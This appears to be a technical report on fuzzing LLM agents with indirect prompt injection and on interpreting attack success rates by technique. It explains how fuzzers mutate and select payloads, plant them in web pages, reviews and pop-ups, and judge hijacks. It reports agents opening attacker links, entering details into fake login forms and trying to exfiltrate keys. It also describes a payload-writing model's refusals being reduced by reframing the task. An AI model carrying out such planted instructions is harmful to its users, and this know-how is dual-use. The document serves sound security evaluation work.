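# Measuring attack success rates by technique when fuzzing LLM agents

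## What a fuzzing campaign against an agent does and counts

Fuzzing is an automated way of testing software. A program generates many inputs, feeds them to the software and records which ones make it fail. Security researchers now apply the method to agents, AI systems in which a large language model (LLM) acts on a user's behalf. The inputs are texts containing hostile instructions, and the agent fails if it carries out those instructions. Researchers often report an attack success rate for each technique, such as 20% of tests for one kind of text and 3% for another. A developer who uses these rates to decide which weakness to fix first needs to know what they measure.

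### Agents and the text they read

An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. It works in rounds, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes. In each round, software combines the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material and a list of tools into one text. The model generates an output from that text, and the software turns the output into an action such as a click or a search. The result can go into the text for the next round, so a web page that the agent opens in round three can appear alongside the user's request in round four.

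*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says agents can be hijacked because developers typically combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands in a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the contents of the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, and a command on a web page consists of the same tokens as a command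 from the user. David C thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads while working for its user, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed the attack working on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they had built.

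Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) give an example of a successful attack in *AGENTVIGIL*. They set up a local copy of a shopping site and asked an agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned good fingerprint resistance. The task takes more than ten steps, including reading the customer reviews. One review, posted from an ordinary customer account, contained an instruction to open a web address unrelated to the request, and the agent opened it.

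This is a hijack, meaning the agent carries out the attacker's goal instead of, or as well as, the user's task. An agent that opens the address and then returns a good list of reviewers still counts as hijacked, and its user may never notice.

Defences so far make a hijack less likely but don't rule it out. Wang and colleagues' payloads (the texts that carry the planted instruction) had a 71% success rate against an undefended agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. Marking tool outputs with special delimiters lowered the rate to 49%, a classifier that looks for injections to 25%, and repeating the user's instructions after every tool call to 12%. The search that produced the payloads targeted the undefended agent, so an attacker who tuned them to a particular defence might well do better.

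### From crashes to hijacks

Fuzzing grew out of an accident that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had dialled in to his workstation from home on a stormy night, and rain on the phone line kept adding stray characters to his commands. The noise was expected, but they were surprised that it crashed basic programs. Miller put the idea on a list of projects for his graduate operating systems class in the autumn of 1988, according to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the UW-Madison page that collects this work. The study appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990.

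A program called fuzz produced streams of random characters, and scripts fed them to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. After each run, the script checked for the "core" file that a crashing program leaves behind and saved it with the input that caused the crash. A run could end in a crash, a hang (the program appeared to loop forever) or success, which meant only that the program ended normally, whether or not its output made sense. Even by this lenient standard, between a quarter and a third of the utilities failed on any given system.

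In testing, an oracle is the procedure that decides whether a test has failed. Miller's oracle required no understanding of what each utility was for, which is a large part of why fuzzing took off. According to UW-Madison, a simple criterion allows a high degree of automation and lets testers compare results across applications and vendors.

A hijacked agent finishes its run and writes a fluent reply rather than crashing, so the oracle has to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. CAISI ran its tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office workspace and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task", and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task. If the goal was to make the agent email private data to a stranger, the oracle can check the stranger's inbox afterwards. Other goals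 leave less evidence, and some testers use a second language model to judge those.

A single failure is also much less informative for an agent than it was in Miller's study, where one crash established that a program had a bug. Nearly any agent will be hijacked eventually. In a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, which CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Agents on every model were hijacked at least once, so only the frequency of success could distinguish the models.

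### Why a payload works once and then fails

Miller's fuzz program could save its output and restart its random number generator from a chosen value, so a tester could repeat a test exactly. Tests on an agent are harder to repeat because the same payload on the same task can hijack the agent in one run and do nothing in the next.

Runs of an agent on the same input usually differ because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves: looking up the order (probability 0.637), escalating the case (0.202), asking a question (0.142) and refusing (0.019). On the same input, the agent therefore escalates the case in roughly one run in five. Each action brings back different information, which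 goes into the text for the next round, so the runs diverge further. In a security test, the agent may follow the planted instruction on one of the unlikely branches.

A tester can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a September 2025 experiment in which researchers at the AI company sent a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

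The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation: when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. But a tester who uses a model through a company's online service usually cannot do this, and no model setting can keep a live web page from changing between runs.

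In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, the average success rate across five injection tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts. A single test is therefore better treated as one sample of a payload's chance of success than as proof that the payload works or fails. An attacker who can easily retry is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

### Once round the loop

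A fuzzer generates new attacks in a loop instead of working through a fixed list. The shopping agent can illustrate one pass of that loop.

The fuzzer starts with a stock of seeds, which are payloads or templates from which it makes new ones. It picks a seed, perhaps a review-like text with a blank for the attacker's goal, and mutates it into a new payload. Wang and colleagues use a small language model for this step, which may, for example, shorten or rephrase the text. The fuzzer plants the new payload in a review and starts the agent on the user's task. When the agent has finished, the oracle checks whether the agent opened the attacker's address, and the fuzzer records the result along with the payload, its seed and the task. A test is one payload run once against one agent on one task. The fuzzer then chooses its next seed, usually based in part on the results so far. A campaign is the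 whole run, from the first seeds to the end of the budget.

In this loop, an outside attacker learns only whether the hijack worked, not how close a failed payload came. Wang and colleagues warn that such sparse feedback can reduce fuzzing to a random search, and one of their remedies is to start with good seeds. Against the o3-mini agent, the handwritten attacks that come with AgentDojo had a success rate of 38%. The initial seeds reached 63% before any mutation, and ten rounds of fuzzing added eight points to reach 71%. The choice of seeds therefore appears to have raised the success rate more than the search did in that campaign.

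### The category score

At the end of a campaign the tester has a long list of tests, each with a yes or a no beside it. To compare techniques, the tester sorts the tests into categories by the kind of attack the payload used, and computes for each category:

category score = hijacks among the category's tests ÷ number of the category's tests

Failed tests stay in the denominator, and a payload that ran five times contributes five tests.

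Not every published success rate is calculated per test. For one of their measurements, Wang and colleagues ran their five best payloads on tasks they had kept out of the search and counted a task as a success if any of the payloads worked on it. Each trial was therefore a task attacked with all five payloads. The two ways of counting can give very different rates. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each of five payloads works on a different 20 of them. The success rate is then 20% per test (100 hijacks in 500 tests) but 100% per task.

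The following campaign is also invented. A fuzzer can run up to 400 tests against one agent that reads web pages, with payloads that use four techniques. Urgent wording presents the planted instruction as something the agent must deal with at once. Page comments are notes in a page's source code that a browser does not display but an agent may still read. Split instructions are spread across different parts of the page, and encoded text hides the instruction in a code that the model has to decode first.

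| Technique | Tests | Hijacks | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 220 | 44 | 20.0% |
| Instructions in page comments | 90 | 9 | 10.0% |
| Instructions split across a page | 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Encoded text | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| All tests | 400 | 63 | 15.8% |

The overall rate in the bottom row depends heavily on how the fuzzer divided its tests among the techniques. If it had run 100 tests of each technique and found the same four scores, the overall rate would have been about 12%, with no change in the agent or the attacks.

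It is unclear from these results which technique is most effective against this agent. Urgent wording has the most hijacks and the highest score, 20%, but it also received more than half of the tests. Split instructions received only 60 tests, and three more hijacks would have raised their score to 20% as well. The score for encoded text depends on a single test.

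## How fuzzers generate payloads and choose the next one

In the invented campaign, urgent wording received 220 tests and encoded text only 30. The search usually causes uneven splits like this, because a technique whose seeds do well early tends to get more tests and more refined payloads. Both affect the technique's category score, so readers need to know how the fuzzer chooses and mutates payloads in order to interpret that score.

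Wang and colleagues' AgentVigil is a black-box fuzzer, meaning its only feedback is whether each attack worked. It follows the same basic loop as *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024), an earlier fuzzer for attacks typed directly into a language model. Later systems mostly keep this loop but replace parts of it.

### Seeds and mutations

AgentVigil's seeds are templates with blanks for details such as the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so one template can produce a payload for every task in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues collected the templates from published research and online sources, and added some based on rules of thumb. Some templates assign the model a role, some imitate the markers that separate parts of its input, and some disguise the instruction so that filters miss it.

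AgentVigil mutates a seed by using a small helper model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) to apply one of five operations, chosen at random. The helper can shorten the seed, expand it with additional context, rephrase it, write a new seed in the same style with different content, or combine elements of two seeds (crossover). These operations are deliberately simple and require no knowledge of the task under attack. Crossover can produce a payload that uses two techniques at once, which makes it harder to categorize the tests later.

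### Scoring a seed

AgentVigil tries each new template on a sample of tasks and computes a score for it:

seed score = (hijacks + C × newly covered tasks) ÷ tasks tried

A task is newly covered if no earlier payload had succeeded on it, and C is a constant that the tester sets. The second term, the coverage bonus, favours templates that succeed on tasks where others have failed. Without it, the score would be the template's success rate.

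Suppose C is 0.5 and the fuzzer tries two templates on 20 tasks each. The first succeeds in hijacking the agent on seven tasks, all of which earlier payloads had covered, so it scores 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. The second succeeds on six tasks, but four of them are new, so it scores (6 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 20 = 0.40. The fuzzer therefore ranks the second template higher, even though it succeeded less often.

This makes the seed score useful for steering a search but unsuitable as a measure of how well a payload works. If the fuzzer retested the second template on the same tasks and got the same six hijacks, the score would drop to 0.30 because the bonus would be gone. A published table should use newly measured success rates instead of seed scores.

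### Choosing between a strong seed and a little-tested one

A fuzzer that always picked the highest-scoring seed would soon be making variations on one early success, while one that picked at random would waste many of its attempts on seeds that rarely work. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call this the exploration versus exploitation dilemma. The standard illustration is a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to spend money to find out which is best.

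Their rule, UCB1, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payout. Applied to seeds, it becomes:

UCB1 value = success rate so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of tests run so far, n is the number of those tests that used this seed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fuzzer tries every seed once, then always picks the seed with the highest value.

For example, a campaign might have run 30 tests with two seeds, with seed A succeeding in 30% of its 20 tests and seed B in 20% of its 10.

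- Seed A: 0.30 + √(2 × 3.40 ÷ 20) = 0.30 + 0.58 = 0.88
- Seed B: 0.20 + √(2 × 3.40 ÷ 10) = 0.20 + 0.82 = 1.02

The fuzzer picks seed B, the weaker one so far, because ten tests are too few to rule out that it is better. If B then fails three times, its success rate falls to 2 in 13 and its bonus shrinks, putting A slightly ahead (0.891 against 0.887). The bonuses are large compared with the success rates at this stage, so the fuzzer spreads its tests fairly evenly at first and concentrates them only later.

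According to Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, UCB1 guarantees that the gambler's expected loss, compared with always playing the best machine, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays, plus a constant. Going from a thousand plays to a million only doubles the logarithm. The guarantee assumes a fixed set of machines whose odds never change, but a fuzzer keeps adding new seeds, so for fuzzing UCB1 is better treated as a sensible rule of thumb.

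AgentVigil also departs from textbook UCB1 by counting a seed's descendants instead of its tests. It keeps a family tree of its seeds, and every new template adds one to the count of each of its ancestors. The bonus is therefore largest for seeds the fuzzer has never mutated, and it gradually shrinks for branches with many descendants. For crossover, the fuzzer takes the top two seeds instead of one.

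The fuzzer allocates tests to techniques based on earlier successes, which can bias comparisons of their category scores.

### What AgentVigil's search achieved

Wang and colleagues used 142 of AgentDojo's task pairs for fuzzing and held out another 173. The search ran for only ten rounds and generated three new templates in each, for a total of 30. On the fuzzing tasks, it raised the success rate against o3-mini from 63% with the initial seeds to 71%.

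They then ran the five highest-scoring templates on the held-out tasks, against the original agent and against agents running on other models.

| Model behind the agent | Handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil's five best |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The 65% suggests that the search found payloads that also work outside the 142 fuzzing tasks. But the right-hand column counts a task as a success if any of the five payloads tried on it worked. The average payload's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if no two payloads worked on the same task, to 65%, if all five worked on the same tasks. Five payloads that each succeeded independently on 19% of the tasks would also produce the 65%. The average payload's rate is probably below the top of this range, because the coverage bonus rewards templates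 for succeeding on different tasks.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the handcrafted attacks, so it is unclear whether the left-hand column had the same advantage. If it shows a single prompt or an average over several, some of the gap on o3-mini comes from comparing five attempts with one. The 63% and 71% may also count multiple attempts. They accompany a graph of coverage over time, and may be the share of tasks on which at least one payload had worked by that point. On a second benchmark, VWA-adv, which consists of web tasks, the graph ends at 70%, but the five selected templates reached only 60% on the same tasks with the same model.

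Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentVigil's payloads did worse than the handcrafted attacks, even though they had five attempts at each task. The same happened on VWA-adv, where they succeeded on 42% of held-out tasks, compared with 51% for the handcrafted attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that simpler prompts work better on Claude. Payloads that a fuzzer has refined against one model can be weaker than the originals against another.

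In ablation tests, the fuzzer stopped improving after about four rounds when its only seeds were AgentDojo's handcrafted prompts. When random selection replaced the scoring and UCB1, it kept improving, but markedly more slowly.

AgentVigil appeared at a conference in November 2025, but the models in the table date from 2024, so the rates don't indicate how often current agents fail. They are still useful as an example of how a search can change a score.

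### Learning more from a failed test

AgentVigil treats all failures alike, whether the agent ignored the payload or carried out nearly all of the attacker's goal. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording which tools the agent calls. This makes it a grey-box fuzzer. It has no access to the model's internals, but the tester can make the software around the model log every tool call.

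If a payload fails but causes a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps it as a seed. It gives the seed up to three mutations: one if the agent used a new tool, one if it moved between two tools in a new order, and one if the sequence as a whole was new. Conventional fuzzers similarly keep inputs that reach new lines of program code. Tracking lines of code works poorly for agents, because the surrounding code can be the same whether the model reads a file or overwrites it.

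A test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, shows how this can help. One of the attacker's goals was to extract the user's private login keys. The agent twice accepted the planted instruction and tried to carry it out, but failed. Each attempt used a different command, and eventually one worked. A black-box fuzzer would have recorded the early attempts as plain failures.

On AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the feedback from tool calls, it achieved 59.6%. The feedback helped most on goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which tend to require more steps. It doubled the success rate on those goals from 21.6% to 43.3%, and added nine or ten points on easy and medium goals.

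These figures measure the share of attacker goals that the agent carried out at least once during a campaign, not the share of tests that succeeded. Each campaign covered one user task and an average of 8.7 attacker goals, and it could run the agent up to 100 times, which allows eleven or twelve runs per goal. If each run had a 10% chance of success, about 70% of the goals would be achieved at least once. The per-test success rate for the same campaign could therefore be far lower than 70.7%.

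The black-box fuzzer in the comparison reached 37.7%, but Zhang and colleagues had to write it themselves because AgentVigil's code was not public. Their version adds every new payload to the pool and mutates each seed once, so it lacks AgentVigil's scoring and selection. It is a reasonable baseline for VeriGrey, but its result doesn't show how well AgentVigil itself would perform.

Other fuzzers use a grade instead of a yes or no. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two methods from jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce prohibited content. In one of them, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model writes several payloads and another grades the agent's first response to each from 1 to 10, according to how far the agent seems willing to comply. TAP keeps the highest-graded payloads,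 and the first model revises them using the grade and the agent's response.

The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 adjustable tokens and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. After 800 steps, the payload is mostly gibberish around the readable instruction.

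GCG has by far the most detailed feedback of these methods, but against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it succeeded in about 24% of tests, compared with about 45% for TAP. In another experiment, on two of AgentDojo's four settings, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's calculated choices with random ones, and the success rate was no lower (roughly 33% with random choices and 25% with calculated ones). Detailed feedback evidently helps only if it guides the search towards better payloads.

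TAP's grades were also often wrong. Only 52% of the attacks on the Qwen agent that its grading model marked as successful had succeeded. These errors misdirected the search but did not inflate the published success rates, because Hofer and colleagues computed those from AgentDojo's own check of what the agent had done.

### Fitting the payload to the task and the page

A template that has to work for any task can include little about the user's request. VeriGrey gives the user's task to the model that mutates payloads and asks it for a payload that makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in that task. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging. Context bridging mattered more than the feedback. Without it, VeriGrey's result on AgentDojo fell from 70.7% to 44.0%.

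Context bridging may also explain why repeating the user's instructions after every tool call did little to stop VeriGrey. A reminder of the user's task probably has little effect on an injected instruction that is presented as part of that task. This defence had cut the success rate of AgentVigil's payloads from 71% to 12%, but when Zhang and colleagues ran new searches against an agent that used it, VeriGrey's result dropped only from 69.7% to 65.2%. The chance to search again can't be the whole explanation, because the black-box tool also searched against the defended agent and its result fell from 41.2% to 17.4%.

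On the web, a payload also needs a place where the agent will read it. AgentDojo provides fixed slots, but an attacker on a real site has to choose between, say, a post's title and a reply to it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. It first monitors the agent as it performs the user's task on a simulated website and lists the parts of each page that the agent encounters. It ranks them by how visible they are to the agent, whether an ordinary user could write there and how much text would fit. It then plants a placeholder in the highest-ranked part, records where the placeholder appears in the model's input, and refines a payload for that position.

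If the full attack fails, MUZZLE checks why. It rewrites the payload if the agent read the instruction but ignored it, and moves to the next place on its list if the instruction never reached the model or was cut short. On a simulated forum, attacks in new posts mostly failed because other posts buried them before the agent arrived, while attacks in replies to existing posts succeeded much more often. A simple score per category would count a payload the agent never read as a failure of the technique.

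Syros and colleagues ran MUZZLE five times on each of 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs (78%) but completed it in only 18 (33%). Either percentage could be reported as a success rate. Both are rates per run rather than per test, since a single run can involve several attempts.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits the payload to the page without knowing the user's task. The attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up that makes logging in seem necessary, with a link to a fake login form. A language model summarises the page, lists what visitors might want to do there and writes candidate texts for the pop-up. Two stand-in models, one of which is also given a warning about suspicious instructions, then predict what an agent would do. A text passes if both predict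 that the agent would go to the login. Texts that fail go into a pool for selection and mutation much like AgentVigil's.

The search doesn't use the agent under test, so the final tests fairly measure how well the texts transfer. Across 80 pages and 1,175 tasks, with four models behind the agent, the agent typed invented personal details into the fake form in 86% of attempts. This rate is not comparable with those on AgentDojo, because here the attacker controls the entire page and the agent already has the details the attacker wants.

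Guo and colleagues also counted the pages on which at least one of nine attempts succeeded. With the agent framework used for the main test, every page met this criterion for all four models. A score like this quickly becomes less informative as attempts are added. Even if each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed on 99.8% of pages.

### Choices that change what a score means

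Instead of searching, a tester could run a fixed list of templates. Each technique then gets the same texts and the same number of tests, and the tester can repeat the exercise on the next version of the agent. But the score may mainly reflect how familiar those texts are, so a low score can be a poor guide to the agent's security. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious add-ons from the public registry of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and ran them with three different models. Only one of the ten worked on each model. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs per add-on, ten worked on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

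Comparisons of this kind can also exaggerate the benefit of searching. Syros and colleagues report that MUZZLE's payloads succeeded in 86.7% of runs, while the fixed templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark, succeeded in 20%. But they chose attacker goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably MUZZLE's successful payloads work when repeated, and is weak evidence of how often a new search would succeed. I expect the fixed templates would compare better with MUZZLE on goals chosen in advance.

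The tester also has to decide whether to tailor each payload to one task or look for one that works on many. Hofer and colleagues tried both with TAP on 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. They repeated each search four times and tested every resulting payload six times, for 24 tests per pair. For the general version, they searched on only 18 pairs for a reusable opening and ending that could be placed before and after any goal. They also compared payloads written by GPT-5 with those written by the weaker GPT-5-mini.

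| Model behind the agent | Model writing the payloads | Tailored to one task | One payload for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

With GPT-5 as both writer and target, tailored and general payloads had nearly the same success rate per test. But the general payloads succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. The tailored payloads worked fairly reliably on a few tasks, while the general ones worked occasionally on many. A single category score would not distinguish these two patterns, though a developer might respond to them differently.

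Searching for general payloads takes less time than searching for a payload for each pair. One general search took about 2.4 hours, whereas a search for a single pair took 0.6 hours, or 48 hours for all 80. However, the score for a general payload rests on very few texts, here four for each combination of writer and target, no matter how many tests the tester runs with them. The score also depends on how similar the new tasks are to the ones in the search. Hofer and colleagues left AgentDojo's travel tasks out of the search. On those tasks, the general payloads worked almost as well against the Qwen agent as they did on familiar tasks, but they never succeeded against GPT-5.

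The choice of writer had the largest effect. When GPT-5-mini wrote the payloads used against the Qwen agent, general payloads were less than a third as effective as tailored ones. The difference disappeared when GPT-5 wrote the payloads for tests on the same agent. A low score for a technique can therefore mean that the agent resists it or that the writer is bad at it, and a tester with only one writer can't tell which.

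The model that writes payloads may also refuse to do so. Under the original instructions, 37% of the final payloads in GPT-5-mini runs that ended without a successful attack were empty because the model had declined to write one. Hofer and colleagues changed the instructions to present the work as a defensive security test, which cut this to 2%, but the share of payloads containing a polite refusal rose from 10% to 21%. In some cases the model wrote a correctly formatted payload that warned the agent not to trust it.

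If the model that generates payloads refuses some techniques more often than others, those techniques will get lower scores even though the agent is no better at resisting them. A tester can check for this by reading a sample of failed payloads from each category and counting how many contain an attack.

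## Deciding whether the agent was hijacked

Every category score depends on an oracle's decisions about individual tests, and some of those decisions are wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this kind of measurement error from sampling error, which comes from running a limited number of tests. Running more tests reduces sampling error, but an oracle that labels one in twenty harmless runs as a hijack will keep doing so at the same rate.

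### Triggers, final states and tool calls

The simplest oracle is a planted trigger, such as the attacker's web address in the shopping example. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist injections, similarly uses a "witness word" that will almost certainly appear in the response if the model follows the planted instruction, and almost never otherwise.

A trigger can still fire when the agent hasn't been hijacked. An agent might open every link on a page to check it, or repeat the witness word while warning the user about the attack. A trigger also misses an agent that tries to follow the instruction but mistypes the address. Opening a link takes only one step, so a high score on this test doesn't show that the agent could complete a bank transfer for an attacker.

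For larger goals, the tester can check the final state of the environment. *AgentDojo* (2024) pairs each attacker's goal with a function that checks whether the agent achieved it, for example by looking for a sent email. The function is ordinary code and always gives the same answer for the same run. But it only detects outcomes its programmer anticipated. It can also miss harm that leaves no trace, such as when the agent sends private data to an outside server in a request the simulation doesn't record.

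Checking only the final state can also miss harm that the agent later reverses. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on nine simulated websites and counted an attack as successful only if its effect was still in place when the agent stopped. A separate check recorded effects that appeared and then disappeared. These temporary effects matter when, for example, an attack makes a private profile public, because a stranger could copy the profile before the agent changes it back.

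False positives arise when the attacker's condition is true for a reason other than a hijack. Huang and colleagues confirm that the condition is false before each test, but an agent could still make it true by accident, for instance by deleting the wrong post. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the same user tasks without any payload and counting the hijacks the oracle records, since all of them are false positives.

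The record of tool calls shows what the agent attempted, including actions it later undid or that left no trace. The tester has to check the arguments as well as the tool's name, because an email the user requested to a colleague and one the attacker wants sent to a stranger use the same tool. Judging by tool calls overcounts successful attacks when a call fails and has no effect, and it misses attacks that work through the agent's final answer, such as a false product recommendation.

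None of these checks detects a payload that disrupts the agent without hijacking it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents completed 61.9% of user tasks without an attack and 44.4% under attack. An agent that stops working whenever it encounters a payload would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers should report the completion rate for user tasks as well.

### When input reaches dangerous code

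Some fuzzers look for flaws in the software around the model. An agent's code may pass the model's output to a function that runs it as a program or a database query, which could let an attacker take over the server. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that monitors such functions and reports a vulnerability when its payload reaches one.

The tool reported 34 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents containing 828 calls to dangerous functions, and a manual review confirmed them all. An earlier tool, LLMSmith, which analyses the code without running it, found ten of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

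But reaching the function doesn't prove an attacker could exploit it. AgentFuzz uses harmless payloads, such as a command that prints a number, and the model might refuse to pass on a malicious one. Liu and colleagues therefore tried real attacks by hand. All 34 worked, but 14 needed extra tricks to get past the model's restrictions and five needed tricks to escape a sandbox.

To look for missed vulnerabilities, Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 of the roughly 800 calls that AgentFuzz had judged safe. They found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the payload and ran it only during a later interaction. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities across all of these calls and found 34 of about 44, or 77%. The paper reports 97% because its list of known vulnerabilities contained only 35. The estimate of ten is rough, since it rests on a single case.

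*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that involve several tools in sequence, and uses a different oracle for each type of vulnerability. Command injection counts as successful as soon as text influenced by the payload reaches the function that runs commands. For code, database and template injection, the tester must also observe an effect. After ChainFuzzer had mutated the payloads, command injection succeeded in 86% of tests and code injection in 82%. The looser rule for command injection could account for this small gap.

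These rates also come from 100 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, 20 of each type. They measure how reliably it can reproduce a known flaw, and would probably be much lower for flaws it had not yet confirmed.

### Agents that start the attacker's task but don't finish it

Suppose a payload tells an agent to change the user's email address. The agent opens the account settings, can't find the right option and stops. A final-state check records a failed attack, although the agent tried to follow the attacker's instruction.

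*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) records separately whether an agent starts the attacker's task and whether it completes it. The agents are tested on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. To identify a start, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the payload diverted the agent from the user's task. To identify completion, a rule checks whether the final state meets the attacker's goal.

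Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks diverted each agent they tested in between 17% and 86% of tests, but no agent completed the attacker's goal in more than 17%. They call this "security through incompetence". It is poor protection because an agent that gets better at its work can also get better at completing the attacker's task.

The choice between the two measures can also change which technique looks more dangerous. WASP's payloads either give the malicious instruction in plain text or ask the agent to follow a link with the instruction hidden in its address. The table shows the results for four agents, with 42 tests of each payload type.

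| Model behind the agent | Link: started | Link: completed | Plain text: started | Plain text: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 7.1% | 23.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 9.5% | 73.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 4.8% | 31.0% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 7.1% |

Instructions in links diverted all four agents more often than instructions in plain text, but three of the four completed the attacker's goal more often with plain text. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the Claude agents, which work from screenshots, may not see the whole address and so lose track of the instruction. The completion rates are based on very few successes. o1 completed the attacker's goal in four tests with links and ten with plain text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in two with links and three with plain text.

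Published results don't always measure attack success the same way, even on the same benchmark. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion on WASP as a successful attack, to err on the side of caution. By that rule, the attack success rate against o1 in Evtimov and colleagues' tests would be 86% instead of 17%.

Completion also depends heavily on how much work the attacker's goal requires. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the same agent software that Evtimov and colleagues had used for that model in WASP, but on different websites and with different attacks. In tests with malicious pop-ups, the agent clicked 83% of the time and completed the attacker's goal 42% of the time, or about one completion for every two clicks. In WASP, the agent completed about one attack for every twelve it started. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5,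 clicked in at most 5.4% of tests of any attack placed on a web page.

A tester can separate an agent's willingness to pursue an attacker's goal from its ability to reach it by varying the goal's difficulty. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses goals that the agent can reach on the current page, one page away or several pages away. AgentDojo, as Hofer and colleagues describe it, instead gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task to test whether the agent can complete it at all. Suppose an agent completes a goal in 30% of runs when its user requests it, and in 15% when the request comes from a payload. The agent may be accepting the planted instruction about half the time.

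An attack can also fail because the agent never read the payload. One of WASP's user tasks is to post a fixed comment on an issue, which the agent can do without reading the description that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this task with one where the correct comment depends on the description. *Harness Matters* (2026) records whether the injected instruction appeared in what the agent observed, and then whether the agent overlooked it or adopted it as a task.

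The category scores in this report count only completed goals. A tester should also record, for each category, how often the payload reached the model and how often the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal. If agents often start on the attacker's goal but rarely complete it, that category may become a serious problem with the next model.

### Judges that read the transcript

A language model judge can detect harm that no fixed rule covers. However, it may also count an agent as hijacked when the agent quotes a payload while rejecting it, or miss an agent that carries out the instruction without comment.

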